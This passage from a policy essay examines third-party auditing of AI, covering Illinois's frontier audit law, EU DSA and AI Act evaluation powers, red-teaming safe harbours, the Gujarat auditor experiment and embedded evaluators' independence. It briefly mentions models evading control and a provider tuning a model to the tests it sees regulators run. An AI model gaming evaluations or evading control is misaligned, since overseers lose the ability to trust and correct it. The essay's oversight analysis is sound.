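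Governments that test models also often depend on developers' consent. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers can give US national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems. Participation is voluntary, as the title of Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) indicates, and the agencies cannot block a launch. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British government's AI safety institute, which raised fears in the UK that only Washington would get to review frontier models. A developer can have good reasons to decline, such as the security of an unreleased model, and a refusal is not evidence of a hidden fault. But a tester that relies on consent cannot require the developer to hand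 over the model or explain its refusal.

A voluntary arrangement becomes much stronger if it is a contract and the party seeking the audit has something to withhold. Suppose the city in the welfare example has not yet bought its fraud program. It can make the purchase conditional on the right to send in an auditor of its choice, to receive logs and notice of updates, to publish the results, and to stop paying if the developer obstructs the audit. Those terms will be much harder to get once the city has run its welfare office on the program for three years. Such a contract protects only the city, because a claimant whose benefits the program stopped is not a party to it and cannot demand an audit the city does not want.

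### Illinois and the duty to be audited

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to undergo regular independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 7 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's main section. A company qualifies if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

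That section requires the company to write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from using models internally. The legislature chose the subjects but left the company to set the thresholds. In effect, the auditor checks whether the company wrote an adequate document and followed it. This gives the auditor something definite to check, but the criteria have the usual weakness of being written by the company under audit.

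The definition of catastrophic risk restricts the audit further. It covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An audit under the Act would not cover the welfare claimants, even if a frontier model scored their claims.

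The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer selects and pays the auditor, but may not make the payment depend on the results.

The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published under the Act. The company may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or forbidding notes and copies. The Act refers to "materials" and does not expressly give the auditor a right to run tests on a model. An auditor who considers such tests necessary would have to argue that the model itself counts as one of these materials, and the company could well disagree.

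The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, recommend improvements, and explain the method and the information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, whose right to request the report is also subject to redactions. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report.

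An auditor cannot compel a company to cooperate but can record its refusal, and the attorney general can then sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalties apply to a company that has no audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework, but not to one that only ignores an auditor's recommendation. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, so its force will depend on how willing that office is to litigate.

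California and New York also regulate frontier developers, but their laws don't require an audit. Both states require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to a comparison of the three laws by Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three laws are otherwise nearly identical and that OpenAI has endorsed their common framework as the basis of a de facto national standard. If other states copy only that common framework, the national standard will not include an audit.

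Some states are instead preparing rules for auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws from 2026. One sets up working groups to write standards for auditing organisations, and the other creates a state registry and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. None of these measures requires developers to hire an auditor.

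### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposed a similar requirement on large online platforms earlier, and Cooley cites it as a precedent for Illinois. The DSA's audit duty covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It therefore applies to the AI systems they use to recommend videos or select advertisements, but not to AI models as such.

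Article 37 requires these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors can demand relevant data, enter the company's premises and ask it questions, and the company must not hamper them or unduly influence their work. They give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the company has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditors' recommendations. If it rejects one, it must explain why and describe what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. The company may remove confidential passages from the public version, but the European Commission and the national regulator receive the complete version.

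These terms are better than an auditor will have in Illinois, where the company does not have to reply to the recommendations and the regulator reads a redacted report.

The first platforms to come under the DSA published their audits in late 2024, and a second round followed a year later. Many of the overall opinions in the first round were negative, but under the Commission's auditing rules a negative conclusion on a single obligation makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that failed one obligation and met fifty gets the same overall opinion as a platform that failed them all. The rule prevents pooling, where a company hides one bad failure behind many small successes, but it also makes the overall opinion nearly useless for comparing companies. Readers who want to compare them have to go through long reports one obligation at a time.

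### A regulator that can look for itself

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, without waiting for the company to hire an auditor. Under Article 92, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, may do so to check compliance if the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to help. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, far more than the penalty in Illinois.

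The Act is vague about access. It mentions programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which leaves much room for legal dispute. In March 2026 the Commission published much more specific draft rules. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed them on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. Under the draft, the Commission could demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. It could also order the provider to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation, because the provider might otherwise see which tests the Commission ran and adjust the model to suit them.

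The European Commission has since adopted the rules as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755. They entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules cover access to models (Article 2), the choice of independent experts, the protection of confidential information and the procedure that can lead to a fine.

Uuk objected that the draft did not require the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings, or even the status of its proceedings. The public might never learn that the Commission had examined a model and been alarmed by it, and a regulator that works in secret is itself hard to hold to account. Uuk proposed redacted summaries and a formal way for researchers and civil society groups to submit evidence. The draft also left the length of an evaluation to the Commission's discretion and did not make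 clear that evaluators could test a version of the model without its safeguards. Both points matter because a regulator can have wide powers and still not examine a model thoroughly.

The Commission also has to decide to use its powers. Article 92 does not subject providers to routine annual evaluations, and the unit responsible had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In October, Euronews reported that the rules were facing their first enforcement test (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Sending questions is a sensible way to begin and far milder than demanding model weights. If a company's answers are evasive, the Commission will have to decide whether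 to use its stronger powers.

US federal agencies have no comparable power over frontier models. At the end of September, Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation and that Trump still opposed it. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in AI had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

### Testing without permission

Much of what the public knows about biased or unsafe systems comes from people who tested them without asking the company's permission. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot, and the company has no say in which tests they run or how they report the results. However, these testers have very limited access, usually black-box, and face some legal risk.

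Online companies' terms of service commonly forbid automated data collection, fake accounts and attempts to get around safeguards, and an outside auditor may need to do all three. In the United States, researchers long feared that breaking such terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. A group of researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination using fictitious profiles took the question to court. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington concluded that violating a website's terms is not by itself a crime under that Act. The ruling comes from a single district court, and it does not prevent a company from suing for breach of contract or closing an account.

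A company can often stop an outside audit by closing the auditor's account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data that volunteers had shared through a browser extension. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. Even if that was a good reason, the company being studied had decided whether the study could continue.

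*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies give up part of this control by making two commitments. (Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses.) The first is a *legal safe harbour*, a promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The second is a *technical safe harbour*, which protects those researchers from having their accounts suspended. Researchers need both, because even if a company promises not to sue them, they can't test its model through a suspended account.

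A criminal could claim to be a researcher, but the proposal protects only people who follow the disclosure rules, whatever their job title. Someone who sells stolen data or publishes a working attack before the company can respond would not qualify. Companies might also let independent bodies such as universities choose which researchers to protect, so that companies do not favour their friends. That would help with account suspensions but could exclude a capable outsider with no affiliation.

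A company that voluntarily grants a safe harbour can withdraw it by changing its terms of service. A legislature could make the safe harbour permanent and extend it to companies that would never volunteer one. Even then, it would only protect researchers, without giving them the right to demand training data, internal test results or an explanation.

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers obtain data from the largest platforms, but only to study systemic risks in the EU. Eligible researchers can get data that is publicly accessible on a platform. For non-public data, a national regulator first vets the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests, able to keep the data secure and willing to publish their results free of charge. The regulator then makes the request to the platform, which can object that it does not have the data or that disclosure would seriously endanger security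 or trade secrets.

The Commission has shown that it will enforce the part on public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first decision of this kind under the DSA. One of the three breaches was obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that barred eligible researchers from collecting public data by automated means. The other two were misleading blue check marks and an inadequate archive of advertisements, so readers can't tell from the total how much of the fine was for obstructing research. But the decision establishes that a platform cannot use its terms of service to override researchers' legal right to data. Nobody has an equivalent right to data from a company that only develops AI models.

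### Should the law require audits?

Many people who want AI companies to be careful still doubt that the law should make them buy audits. Their best argument is that nobody yet knows how to do the audits well. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and that experts hardly agree on the key risks. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist yet for frontier AI. Trump made the point more roughly, telling reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. If the law requires a yearly report anyway, auditors may check whatever is easy to check.

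Some useful audits don't require mature science. Suppose a company's framework promises a test for help with biological weapons before every release. An auditor can use dates and records to establish whether the company ran that test, even if experts disagree about how good the test is. Checks of this kind are most of what Illinois requires, and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. In financial auditing, the legal requirement also came before the formal standards. US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 made audits compulsory for public companies, and the accounting profession adopted its formal list of generally accepted auditing standards only in the late 1940s. The legal requirement gave accountants more reason to write those standards.

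Cost is a weaker objection for frontier developers, since the Illinois duty begins at $500 million in revenue. It is stronger for a small firm that sells one hiring tool, and a legislature that copied the Illinois rules for such firms might drive some of them out of business without making hiring any fairer. Audits also create legal risk. Cooley warns its clients that an audit report can become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in litigation. For the public, that is largely the purpose of the report, but companies may respond by writing less down or by routing sensitive discussions through their lawyers. Cooley advises developers to review the role of legal privilege in the audit process.

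Audits could also give false comfort, which is more troubling. The Transparency Coalition, which supports mandatory audits, compares AI auditors with accounting firms. It cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had approved the accounts of the fraudulent energy company Enron, as proof that auditors have a reputation to protect. But those audits had also reassured Enron's shareholders until it was too late. A legal requirement makes the reassurance more convincing, because people assume that a company that passed a required audit must be safe. In Illinois, passing will mean only that the company substantially complied with a law about catastrophic risk and, in large part, with its own promises.

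Voluntary audits can also give false comfort, and the company can more easily choose what they cover, so this risk is a weak reason to prefer them to mandatory ones. It does justify stating each audit's limits prominently and having checks other than the hired auditor. New York's experience with hiring tools showed that a mandate achieves little if the responsible agency rarely looks beyond the published reports. The DSA combines annual audits with a regulator that can investigate for itself, and the case against X shows why it needs both. The Commission opened that case in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared.

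## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

Even where the law requires an independent audit, as in Illinois and the EU, the company chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Most audit markets work this way. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of. A law can forbid a company to pay more for a good report, as the Illinois Act does, but the company can still decide whether to hire the same auditor again.

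### Five threats to independence

Suppose the city in the welfare example commissions an audit of its fraud program. The city can influence the auditor without offering a bribe, and perhaps without meaning to.

The city's first opportunity to influence the audit is *selection*. The city might ask three firms how they would test the program, then hire the one whose method is least likely to find a disparity. All three may be honest, but the city has still biased the result. If many clients do this, firms with demanding methods lose business to lenient ones.

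*Payment* gives the city influence over the auditor once the work has begun. The city can hint that another contract depends on how smoothly this one goes. It can also offer a fee so low that the auditor can't afford to test properly.

An auditor who takes no money may still depend on future access. If a university team publishes a harsh report, the city might say the next year that it has no time to answer the team's questions. This dependence may be the strongest pressure on nonprofit evaluators of frontier AI, because they can't do much of their work without access to unreleased models.

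*Hiring* can give individual auditors a conflict of interest even when their employer has none. An analyst who hopes to join the developer at twice her salary has a reason to go easy on it. People who move from the developer to the auditor may still have friends there, and some may still own shares in it.

The auditor may also sell advice to the city. A firm that does both jobs could lose both contracts over one unfavorable audit. It may also have to judge a program that its own consultants helped set up.

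A remedy for one of these threats often does nothing about the others. For example, having a charitable foundation pay for the whole audit would not stop the analyst from wanting the job.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and sent a report to the state regulator.

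The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees for a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

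Duflo and her co-authors worked with the regulator to test a reform on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 they randomly placed about half of the plants in a new system for two years and left the rest in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. *Random assignment.* The researchers drew lots to decide which auditor went to which plant.
2. *Central payment.* A common fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
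3. *Back-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the old system. This let the researchers compare what auditors reported with the actual pollution from the pipes and chimneys.

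Under the old system, the auditors' readings bore little relation to the back-checks. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the back-checks put 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, but only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. The auditors were evidently inventing numbers low enough to pass and high enough to look plausible.

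Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system reported about 85% of readings as compliant, while the back-checks found 56%. In the new system the figures were about 67% and 62%. The gap shrank from 29 percentage points to 5, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. This is good evidence that the incentives, rather than a few crooked firms, caused the false reports.

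Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at these plants than at the others. The fall came from water pollutants and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from honest audits. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was less than 50% over it.

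The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so they could not measure what each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A well-paid auditor could take the money and invent the readings as before if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers without random assignment. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but that comparison was not randomised.

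Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the researchers' own network. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL credits the experiment with a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the published paper found no statistically significant fall in air pollution.

### What carries over to AI

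New York's hiring audits are the closest match to Gujarat's. Many employers use similar tools, the law fixes the statistic, and the employer picks the auditor. The city could assign auditors at random, charge employers a set fee, and have a second team recompute one impact ratio in five from the original data. This would catch invented or careless figures, but it would not catch employers that decline to publish, which seems to be the larger problem in New York. The Gujarat reform did not solve that problem either. About 30% of plants filed no audit under both the old and new systems, and the researchers suspect that, under the old one, especially dirty plants were among those that did not file.

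Frontier AI is a harder case because two competent teams might disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. A second team could rerun a test of dangerous capabilities on a saved copy of a model and expect a similar answer, just as a second engineer can when measuring the same chimney ten days later. But if auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with the second team about safeguards, they would learn to give conventional opinions.

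Gujarat also had dozens of certified firms that could all do the same job. Few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and those that can may know little about information security, so assigning AI auditors at random could easily send the wrong specialists. Duflo and colleagues note a similar problem in financial auditing, where an auditor must first learn a client's books, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such settings.

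The plants in Gujarat cleaned up because their regulator could cut off their electricity. Most of the adverse findings about frontier models that the Belfer Center reviewed led to no comparable action, so more truthful audits might change AI companies less than they changed the plants.

The failure of the old rules is still relevant to AI audits. Certification, compulsory rotation and the threat of disqualification did not keep auditors honest while plants chose and paid them. A legislature that gave AI auditors a licence and a code of ethics, and left the rest to the market, would repeat an arrangement that failed badly.

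The experiment did not examine auditors who sell advice to clients or go to work for them. Enron is the usual example of those threats. In 2000 the company paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, and some of its senior accountants were former Andersen staff. After Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to public companies they audit and required the partner in charge to rotate every five years. It also made members of the audit team wait a year before taking a top financial post at the client. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. A levy on public companies and brokers funds the board, so it does not depend on fees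 from the firms it inspects. The client still pays the auditor, although a committee of independent directors now does the hiring. Duflo and colleagues note that lawmakers did not adopt mandatory rotation of audit firms, which three former heads of the securities regulator had supported.

### The pymetrics audit

An early AI audit, of the startup Pymetrics, shows how much a well-run arrangement between a company and its auditor can achieve, and where it falls short. Pymetrics screened job applicants with twelve short computer games. For each job, it trained a model to pick out applicants who played like the employer's best staff. It promised that every model it deployed would satisfy the four-fifths rule.

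In 2020 pymetrics paid a team at Northeastern University to check that promise. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the work as a *cooperative audit*, in which outsiders examine a company with its help. Pymetrics gave the team its proprietary source code, for use only in the audit, along with documentation and data. The team concluded that the software did what pymetrics promised and had adequate safeguards against human error and deliberate tampering. A black-box audit could not have established that, because it would not have shown how staff might bypass a check.

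The researchers disclosed the relationship. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. According to a footnote, they contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. The Northeastern team also wrote that it had developed protocols to protect its independence. Still, a reader who wants an outsider's judgement may reasonably dislike having the auditee's staff as co-authors.

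The audit's scope deserves more criticism than its authorship. The auditors asked five questions, all about fairness guarantees that the company had made. They checked the company's pre-deployment tests of its models at two cut-offs, which passed the top 50% or the top 30% of players. Employers could set their own cut-offs, and those tests would give little reassurance to an employer that interviewed only the top 5%. Passing the four-fifths rule also doesn't show that the games are relevant to the job, since a tool that picked applicants at random would normally pass if there were enough of them.

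A good contract can stop the company from linking the fee to the result or blocking publication, but it can't make up for questions that nobody asked. The company also volunteered for the audit, and a firm with a badly biased tool would be much less likely to invite a university to read its code. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which examines early audits of this kind and the incentives around them, argues that without meaningful standards, nobody can guarantee that hiring algorithms will make employment fairer.

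Wilson and his co-authors wanted their example to encourage other companies to take part. That is a sensible aim for a voluntary audit, but it gives an auditor a reason to make the experience agreeable for the company.

### Embedded evaluators

Frontier companies are now trying a much closer form of cooperation, in which an outside assessor, called an *embedded evaluator*, works inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both said they would welcome such evaluators (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026).

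On 18 September a network of evaluation organisations replied with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

1. *Independence.* Frontier companies must not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps editorial control and discloses and reduces its conflicts of interest.
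2. *Several viewpoints.* Each company admits more than one evaluation organisation, with different expertise, and lets them disagree openly.
3. *Transparency.* Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board.
4. *Protection from retaliation.* The company does not sue evaluators over reasonable work that makes it look bad, and their funding continues in such cases.
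5. *Access.* Evaluators see what senior staff doing similar risk assessments can see, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The conditions cover advice and payment well, and the protection from retaliation helps secure future access. Using several evaluators also makes it harder for a company to rely on one friendly firm. But the company still selects them all, and the letter has no specific rule on staff who move between evaluators and companies. Several signatories run organisations that could be hired as evaluators, though that doesn't make their conditions wrong.

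The letter refers to a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which the Forum published on 4 December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator that founded and chairs the Forum. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions and includes a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish with their reports. Two of the conditions are that the company under evaluation must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and that the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest.

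In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has many loopholes. One question on its checklist is whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

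Bak-Coleman's examples suggest that the gap matters in practice. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, assessed Anthropic with a team that included someone in talks about a job there. METR correctly answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this example, so METR apparently told readers more than the checklist required. In another case, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention his earlier job.

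The standard also allows a competitor to control the evaluator, if the evaluator discloses any stake the competitor holds. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Nobody has shown that Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire's work. If it did, Goodfire might be too hard on OpenAI rather than too soft, and OpenAI could dismiss even a sound finding as a rival's attack.

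Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four choices as credible but argued that the agreements did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI had presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the agreements, warned that such work might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Apollo also offers a product called Watcher. If a company that Apollo evaluates became a large Watcher customer, that would be the kind of business the Forum's letter rules out.

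Bak-Coleman's broader complaint is about charitable money. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced links among AI companies, wealthy investors, the charities they fund and the evaluators those charities support, with staff moving among them. He asked how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the organisations that inspected oil companies. METR's own policy includes a similar test of whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of every potential conflict.

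The comparison is fair with regard to public trust, but it does not show that a donor changed any finding. The likely direction of influence is also less clear than in the oil example. A donor who holds shares in an AI company may want mild reports, while one who fears human extinction may want alarming ones, and the same person can be both. Evaluators should disclose their main donors' stakes in AI companies so that readers can judge for themselves.

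### Comparing the remedies

None of the common remedies covers all five threats.

| Remedy | Threats it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funds | Payment | The company may still choose the auditor and offer jobs |
| Assignment by a third body | Selection, and the hope of repeat business | Companies may put pressure on the assigning body |
| Access that the company can't withdraw | Future access | Selection, payment and jobs |
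| Cooling-off periods | Hiring | Long-term job hopes, and a smaller supply of experts |
| Disclosure | All five, but weakly | The conflict itself |
| Limits on revenue from one client | Payment and advice | Too few clients to make the limit workable |

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) combines the first two remedies in the table. Congress would create a clearinghouse that accredits auditors, collects fees from AI companies and assigns an auditor to each job. This is close to the Gujarat model, although the clearinghouse could match auditors to the work instead of drawing lots. The plan's weakness is that paying the fees would be voluntary, so a company that expected a bad audit could stay out unless its customers, insurers or the law made that expensive.

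Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls for AI institutions modeled on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, before a disaster forces governments to create them. The TÜV bodies grew out of nineteenth-century associations that inspected steam boilers. Boiler owners paid for those associations and shared an interest in finding dangerous boilers, because each owner's boiler could blow up his own factory. An AI company can more easily leave the damage to other people, so a pool run by the industry would need outside control.

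Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so that a former employee can't immediately audit her old company and an auditor can't immediately join a company she has audited. These periods are easy to write into a contract, but they would exclude many experts, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at frontier companies. An expert who had to wait two years would return with badly outdated knowledge. A ban on auditing only one's own former employer would exclude fewer experts, though a former OpenAI employee with OpenAI shares shouldn't audit Anthropic either.

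Disclosing conflicts of interest takes little effort, and evaluators should do it. But if one of a report's seven authors once worked for the auditee, readers can't easily tell how much to discount the report. An evaluator who has disclosed a conflict may also feel free to be less careful. Disclosure works better when it has a consequence, such as removing the person from the team.

Revenue limits come from accountancy, where the international code of ethics treats a public-interest client that provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. If the client stays above 15% for five years, the firm normally has to give it up. A firm whose clients all pay equal fees needs at least seven of them to stay within the limit. Only six companies signed the White House accord. An auditor with this whole market as its only clients would exceed the limit, because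 each company would provide about 17% of its fees. Frontier auditors would therefore need other income, and if it came from grants, Bak-Coleman's questions about donors would apply again.

The DSA has a more practical rule on advice. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell it any for the next 12. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. Both rules would transfer easily to AI, but they apply to firms, so they would not stop an individual auditor from leaving for a job at the platform.

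If a legislature could adopt only one of these remedies, the best choice would be to have a third body assign auditors. When companies can't pick their auditors, auditors can't win business by being lenient, and the influence a company gains by paying its auditor weakens. The body must be able to consider expertise, and someone has to check that it doesn't quietly accept the auditors a company prefers.

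### Competence and supervision

Auditing a frontier company takes knowledge of machine learning, information security and corporate governance, and for some risks also biology or psychology. Brundage and his co-authors suggest that organisations subcontract or form consortia, because few will have all this expertise in-house. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that people question both the state of the science and evaluators' independence.

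In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people working in or near algorithmic auditing and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of key findings, a role for the people most likely to be harmed, and formal evaluation of auditors, possibly leading to accreditation. In *Outsider Oversight*, published the same year, Raji and three other colleagues studied audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI developers accountable, and that much depends on how governments design the institutions around the audits.

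*Accreditation* means that a recognised body checks whether an auditor is fit to do a certain kind of work. In AI, it is most developed for audits of management systems. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI, including how it assigns responsibilities and handles risks. A certification firm can audit a company against this standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those firms, such as staff competence, and a national accreditation body can use it to assess them.

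This gives the certifiers some supervision, but the certificate is easy to misread. It shows that a company has a system for managing AI, not that any particular product is fair or safe. The city could hold a valid certificate and still run a welfare program that flags twice as many immigrants.

The British government is moving more slowly towards accrediting AI auditors. Under its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, a consortium will first draft a voluntary code of ethics for auditors and a description of the skills they need, which could later support professional certification. The government also announced £11 million for new assurance methods. It makes sense to settle what auditors should know before licensing them, but a voluntary code will mostly attract auditors who would have behaved well without it.

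The EU also has to choose experts for evaluations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records a workshop that the AI Office held on the qualifications and independence these experts need. If a regulator appoints the evaluators, the company being audited doesn't choose them, but the regulator may compete with AI companies for the same small group of specialists.

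A licence shows that an auditor was competent when examined, but inspections are needed to check the quality of later work. Brundage and his co-authors propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. They also want companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists to fund public assessments of audit quality. An inspector might select a few finished audits each year, read the auditor's working papers, rerun some tests and interview the staff. That would come close to Gujarat's back-checks without requiring every AI judgement to have one right answer.

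Supervisors can fail too. AI companies will have far more staff than civil rights groups to help write the standards. An accreditation scheme could also shut out the journalists, academics and community groups who test systems without permission. One solution is to require accreditation only for audits that satisfy a legal duty, and leave everyone else free to investigate and publish.

### The case for internal audits and for letting the auditee pay

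Some of the most useful auditing may happen inside the company. Its own auditors know the code, can examine a system months before release and can raise problems while they are still easy to fix, none of which is possible for an outsider who arrives two weeks before launch. Internal audits also leave records for others to check. In a comment cited in NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, IBM argued that organisations should document their assessments of high-risk uses in detail, keep them for a minimum period and make them auditable.

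When internal auditors find something the company would rather not hear, managers can overrule them, and the public may never learn that they objected. Letting auditors report directly to independent board members helps, as does protecting employees who go to a regulator, but the company is still answering to itself. The developers' own Frontier Model Forum presents outside assessments as a way to confirm internal claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. That division of labour is fair if the outsiders can also examine things the company has made no claims about.

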